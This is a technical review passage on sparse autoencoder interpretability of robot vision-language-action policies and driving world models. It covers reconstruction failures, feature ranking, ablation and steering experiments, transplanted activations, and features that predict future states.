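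The comparison with a robot is limited because adding a token has an exactly known effect on the text, whereas a robot's push may move the mug, miss it or knock it over. Branching a text can show which features respond to a choice, but testing whether a feature represents the physical result of an action requires something outside the model that responds to the action.

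## Sparse autoencoders on robot policies that act in a closed loop

Robot policies allow an external check on SAEs that text does not, because a robot's actions change what its camera sees next. In this closed loop, researchers can replace an activation with its SAE reconstruction at every step, or change a single feature, and observe what the robot does.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, fitted an SAE to layer 16 of OpenVLA, a VLA policy with seven billion parameters. The SAE explained 99.9% of the variance in the activations, but replacing the activations with its reconstructions reduced OpenVLA's success rate on simulated tasks from 68.0% to 0.0%. The same test hardly affected another policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, which succeeded at least 95.8% of the time at every layer they tested.

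### Why a good reconstruction can stop a robot

The tasks come from LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm moves household objects, for example by putting a bowl on a stove. OpenVLA writes each movement as seven tokens and chooses each token from 256 values. $\pi_{0.5}$ has two parts. A backbone called PaliGemma reads the images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, computes a series of upcoming movements as continuous numbers. These are some of the results, using SAEs with about 64 active features:

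| Policy and layer | Variance explained | Success, real activations | Success, reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, 0 | 0.911 | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, 16 | 0.999 | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, 24 | 0.998 | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, 31 | 0.995 | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ backbone, 11 | 0.963 | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ action expert, 17 | 0.959 | 96.4% | 97.2% |

Jin and colleagues attribute OpenVLA's failure to its action tokens. A small error in an early layer can change which value the model chooses for a token. The arm then moves slightly differently, which changes the next image and so the next choice. Suppose an SAE changes one token in a thousand. A task of 200 steps takes 1,400 tokens, so only about a quarter of attempts would avoid any change.

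Failed attempts typically ended in a stall. OpenVLA's actions shrank to almost zero, so the next image looked the same as the last and the policy kept producing nearly the same action. Layer 31 did better than layer 16 despite a slightly worse reconstruction, possibly because it is the last layer, so an error there has the fewest later layers in which to grow.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) provides some support for this account. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous actions, still succeeded in 80% of attempts with SAE reconstructions. However, the two models were also trained differently, and *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* suggests another possible cause. In that study, linear readouts of quantities relevant to the robot's actions were accurate in $\pi_{0.5}$ but poor in OpenVLA, so an SAE's linear decoder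 may suit OpenVLA less well.

An SAE can also explain 0.999 of the variance and still lose a lot of information, because the variance is summed over all directions. Suppose one direction in the activations has a variance of 1,000 and the direction for the mug's position has a variance of 1. An SAE that leaves out the mug's position would still explain 99.9% of the variance.

Changes over time are especially easy to lose. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, fitted SAEs to three networks that predict road scenes and plan a car's path. On average, the SAEs explained 68% of the variance of the activations but only 44% of the variance of their changes between consecutive observations. To see why, let $R^2$ be the share of variance explained and $\rho$ the correlation between consecutive activations. If the SAE's errors at the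 two moments are independent, the share explained for the change is

$$R^2_{\text{change}} = 1 - \frac{1 - R^2}{1 - \rho}$$

If an SAE reconstructs activations with $R^2 = 0.999$, and activations at neighbouring time steps have a correlation of $\rho = 0.999$, the SAE could still explain none of the variance in how the activations change between steps. This assumes that the reconstruction errors at neighbouring steps are uncorrelated. In practice the errors are probably similar, so they partly cancel and less is lost.

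Grant and colleagues found a similar problem when an SAE receives the average of a policy's action tokens instead of each token separately. In $\pi_{0.5}$, there are 50 of these tokens, and averaging removes the differences between them. These are the success rates with reconstructions in place:

| Policy | SAE on each token | SAE on the average |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
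| SmolVLA | 67% | 66% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |

For $\pi_{0.5}$, the SAE on averaged activations explained more than 95% of the variance, but Grant and colleagues believe it lost the distinction between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. They also tried a loss that makes the codes of neighbouring timesteps similar, as Temporal SAEs do for text. Task success fell on all five policies, although the similarity of neighbouring codes rose from 0.86 to 0.997. Rewarding persistence may help find the topic of a document, but a robot has to detect brief events such as its gripper closing.

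### Choosing which features to test

Testing a feature means running the robot many times, so researchers need a shortlist of features to test. Jin and colleagues started from events in the robot's motion, which they found without using the SAE. They used an algorithm to reduce the hand's path to the fewest waypoints whose connecting straight lines stayed close to it, which gave about four to seven waypoints per attempt. They then grouped each task's waypoints by camera image, hand position, gripper status and progress through the attempt, and kept the groups that appeared in at least half of the attempts. These groups correspond to events such as grasping, carrying and releasing.

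A feature ranks highly if its activity changes at these events. For a waypoint at time $t$, its score is

$$s = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_{\delta=-5}^{5} \tilde q(\delta)\,\bar z_{t+\delta}\Big)$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the feature's average value at time $t$ and $\tilde q$ is a template for a brief pulse, a step up or a step down. Each template has mean zero and length one. A feature that stays at 10 therefore scores 0, while one that rises from 0 to 1 at the waypoint scores 1.65 with the step-up template. The method misses events that do not change the hand's path, such as an object slipping in the gripper.

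Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, instead sort features by their activity across the training demonstrations. General features respond to one kind of event, such as grasping, in many demonstrations, while memorised features respond to a sequence from particular demonstrations. The researchers labelled some features by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest from statistics such as coverage, the share of demonstrations in which a feature is active at least once. General features typically had a coverage of 0.2 to 0.9 and switched on more than once per demonstration. Memorised features often stayed on for long stretches.

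The large majority of features were memorised. Fine-tuning on small datasets increased memorisation, and training on larger, more varied data produced more general features. But a general feature can still mix variables. For example, a feature that merges the hand with the mug it carries would be active in many demonstrations and so count as general.

For $\pi_{0.5}$, both teams used dictionaries with only as many atoms as the activations have dimensions. Swann and colleagues report that larger dictionaries mostly added features that were never active. If the network stores more variables than its activations have dimensions, a dictionary of this size cannot give each variable its own atom.

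Another way to choose features is by the outcome of the attempt. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) ranked attempts by each OpenVLA feature's highest sustained activity. For one feature, 29 of the top 30 attempts failed. This feature was usually active while the arm hovered almost still near an object. However, failed attempts run to the 520-step limit, which gives a feature more time to reach a high value. Hovering may also be a symptom of failure rather than its cause, and Rogers and colleagues did not test this by editing the feature.

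They also found that all the features together predicted failure as well as the raw activations did, with scores of 0.81 and 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. The features came from layer 0, where Jin and colleagues' reconstructions reduced success to zero. The two teams trained different SAEs, but their results suggest that SAE features can contain enough information to predict failure without containing the information the policy needs to act.

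### Switching off one feature

To test a single feature, Jin and colleagues change the activation $h$ to

$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\,z_i\,d_i$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's current value and $d_i$ is its atom. Setting $\alpha = 0$ switches the feature off, and values above 1 amplify it. The edit keeps the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so the reconstruction problem in OpenVLA does not distort this test.

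The table shows success rates after switching off one feature throughout each attempt, averaged over the top five features for OpenVLA and the top three for $\pi_{0.5}$:

| Policy and layer | No edit | Ranked by events | Ranked by average activity | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ backbone, 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ action expert, 0 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
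| $\pi_{0.5}$ action expert, 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ action expert, 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, selecting features whose activity changed at events turned up more influential features than selecting those with high activity. In the action expert, both methods turned up features whose removal stopped the robot almost completely, so we can learn little about events from those results. No single feature mattered much in the backbone, but when Jin and colleagues switched off 16 random features together at layer 0, success on one set of tasks fell from 97.8% to 8.0%.

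Grant and colleagues also found large differences between networks. In most layers of the action networks of $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.5, at least 40% of single-feature tests lowered success by 50 points or more, compared with fewer than 10% in almost every layer of the other three policies. They suggest that the tests without an effect involve concepts that the network spreads over several features.

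The random features are a weak baseline, because the size of the edit depends on the feature's value. Switching off a feature that is usually large changes the activation more than switching off one that is usually small. Jin and colleagues therefore also compared different directions using edits of equal size. In the last layer of the action expert, these edits had the following effects:

| Direction | Success |
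|---|---|
| No edit | 99.0% |
| SAE feature | 77.0% |
| Principal component | 79.5% |
| Single coordinate of the activation | 83.0% |
| Independent component | 84.0% |
| Random direction | 89.0% |

The SAE feature had the largest effect, but its advantage over a principal component (a direction along which the activations vary strongly) was within the margin of error. So directions that influence the robot are easy to find without an SAE. In OpenVLA, none of the edits had a clear effect at this strength.

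This is unsurprising. If $f(h)$ is the robot's movement, a small edit of size $\epsilon$ along $d$ changes it by about

$$f(h + \epsilon d) - f(h) \approx \epsilon\,\nabla f(h)\cdot d$$

Only directions at right angles to the gradient $\nabla f(h)$ have no effect. If the robot's reach depends on the mug's position $p$ and not on the block's position $q$, an edit along the mixed direction $p + q$ still changes the reach. A feature that merges the two positions would therefore pass the test. The same edit can also have a different effect in another state, because the gradient depends on $h$.

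An SAE's top features can also strongly affect the policy even when they mostly change from one training run to the next. Jin and colleagues retrained the SAE with other random seeds, and at most two of the top five features matched between any two runs. Yet for each of the three SAEs they tested in the last layer of the action expert, switching off one of its own top features lowered success by 67 to 89 points on average.

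### The same edit in other tasks and at other moments

If a feature represented an event in one task, removing it should lower success most in that task. Jin and colleagues tested this with 30 features per policy, each chosen for an event in a particular task. In OpenVLA, switching a feature off lowered success by 17.8 points in that task and by 17.3 points in a different one. In the action expert, a weaker edit lowered success by 24.0 points in the feature's own task and by 26.9 points in the other. The features seem to contribute to movements that many tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

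Timing made more difference. In 12 tasks that $\pi_{0.5}$ could normally complete, switching off one feature for the whole attempt reduced success to 16.7%. Success was 71.1% when the feature was off only for the 30 steps before the usual end of the task, and 58.3% when it was off only for an earlier period of 30 steps. In one task, success was 0.0% with the earlier edit and 46.7% with the later one, while in another it was 80.0% with the earlier edit and 33.3% with the later one. The size of each edit depends on how active the feature is at the time, so the two periods may differ in edit strength as well as timing.

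Jin and colleagues also measured how high the robot lifted objects, because a success rate does not show how it moves. Amplifying one feature by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher than usual, and amplifying another made it lift the bowl 6.1 cm higher, with no failures in either case. The second feature came from the random sample, not from any of the rankings.

A feature that changes the height of a lift need not be a variable for height, as a third feature shows:

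| Strength of the feature | Change in bowl lift | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14.1 cm | 0 of 30 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 cm | 29 of 30 |
| 1.5 | +0.9 cm | 29 of 30 |
| 2 | +0.6 cm | 30 of 30 |

Most of the effect comes from switching the feature off, which stops the robot from doing the task at all. Doubling the feature raises the bowl no more than multiplying it by 1.5 does. When Jin and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated one, amplifying the feature reduced the lift by 4.1 cm on average. The feature therefore affects lifting, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the rest of the network's state.

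Jin and colleagues also tested $\pi_{0.5}$ on a real arm that had to approach either red or yellow chips. In the last layer of the action expert, suppressing features more strongly left the hand farther from the chips named in the instruction. Results in earlier layers were noisier. The distance alone does not identify what the features represent, because the hand might end up farther away if the policy has lost information about the colour or if the arm moves less accurately. They could not reliably control which colour the arm approached, and they kept the edits small because large ones could make the arm move dangerously.

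*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a method that finds directions for concepts such as speed without an SAE, by matching parts of the network to words. Jin and colleagues used it to find directions for red and yellow, but adding them did not consistently move the arm towards the matching chips either.

### An object or a remembered place

Memorised features show most clearly why successful steering does not prove that a feature represents a variable such as an object's position. Suppose a feature is active only during one demonstration, in which the mug stood 12 cm to the right. Adding its atom might send the hand to that spot wherever the mug is now. The policy might well use this feature, but it would represent one recorded movement. A feature for the mug's position would have to change when the mug moves.

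Swann and colleagues have better evidence for some of their general features. Steering these features produced behaviour that matched their labels across different tasks and scenes. Such features are therefore unlikely to be specific to a single demonstration, although each could still combine several variables that change together.

Grant and colleagues argue that steering a single feature cannot show whether a policy responds to an object or to its location, because the two always went together in the training data. To separate the two, they recorded activations from the action expert of $\pi_{0.5}$ during one task and wrote them into its last two layers during another. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the robot's actions resembled those of the first task more than those of the second.

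On a real arm, the transplant produced the recorded task in 26 of 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm. The arm went to the old position in all 50 attempts, even when that meant closing its gripper on nothing. They conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed coordinates.

However, the last two layers are so close to the output that overwriting them at every action token almost amounts to replaying the recorded commands. This is especially true of the tests on the real arm, which also reused the random noise from which $\pi_{0.5}$ generates its actions. The arm would then return to the old position even if the policy had worked out that position from the image. Without the transplant, the arm went to the moved object, so the policy can follow an object over this distance. The benchmark results that Grant and colleagues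 cite are better evidence of memorised positions, since $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded at most 38% of the time when objects were slightly away from their usual positions.

A simpler test for a single feature would be to move only the mug between otherwise identical scenes. A feature for the mug's position should change steadily with the distance moved, while a feature for a remembered demonstration should stay the same or switch off.

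### Features for what happens next

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, propose applying an SAE to predicted changes of state instead of to states. They first trained a probe to predict, from OpenVLA's activations $a_t$, how the embedding $e_t$ of the scene would change over the next $K$ steps:

$$f(a_t) \approx e_{t+K} - e_t$$

On new data, the best probes explained 9% to 18% of the variance for one step and 52% to 67% for 30 steps. Probes given only the current embedding did worse. Molinari and colleagues take this as evidence that OpenVLA has an internal model of the world.

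In their plan, an SAE would split the predicted change into features that a person could check before the robot acts. For example, if the robot is about to pick up a mug, a mug feature might weaken where the image shows the table and strengthen near the arm. But they never trained this SAE, so there are no features to inspect or test causally. Their probes also predict an average over the whole image, so the probes cannot yet show where a change would happen.

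The probe results don't show that OpenVLA can predict the effect of an action. Under a fixed policy, a robot that has just grasped a mug nearly always lifts it next. A probe could therefore predict the next 30 steps by recognising the stage of the task. An SAE fitted to these predictions would have the same limitation.

Some newer policies, called world-action models, learn to predict future scenes as well as actions. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) compared four of them with three ordinary VLA policies and extended Swann and colleagues' statistics to classify SAE features as memorised, reactive (about the present situation) or predictive. A feature can count as predictive if, for example, its atom resembles later activations or its activity helps predict later actions.

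At most 1.2% of the features in the ordinary policies were predictive. In LingBot-VA, a model that generates future images before it chooses an action, the share was 17.0% for activations about the current image and 53.2% for those about the generated future. The ordinary policies don't generate future images, so they have no figure comparable to the 53.2%. The measure also favours activations that change slowly, because an atom that resembles one such activation will also resemble the next.

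Mai and colleagues suggest that predictive features help explain why world-action models often handle objects more cleanly. Their results fit this explanation only loosely. Another world-action model, Cosmos Policy, disturbed the wrong objects least, although only 5.9% of its features about the future were predictive. LingBot-VA disturbed them much more, but it was tested on only one of the four sets of tasks, so the comparison is uneven. Mai and colleagues did not edit any features, and they describe their evidence as associative rather than causal.

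Tao and colleagues intervened on a driving model, SimWAM, using groups of up to four atoms instead of single SAE features. They chose two simulated scenes in which SimWAM's plan led to a collision. They added a direction from a group associated with cars in one scene and removed a group associated with roads in the other. Both edits slowed the car and prevented the collision for all three random seeds.

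However, these edits came from a search on the same scenes, and the changes were 10.3 and 2.5 times as large as the original activations. Edits of that size push the network far from its normal states, so slower driving is weak evidence about what either group represents. The car also followed a single four-second plan without replanning, so the test does not show how the edited model would respond to the situation its slower approach created.
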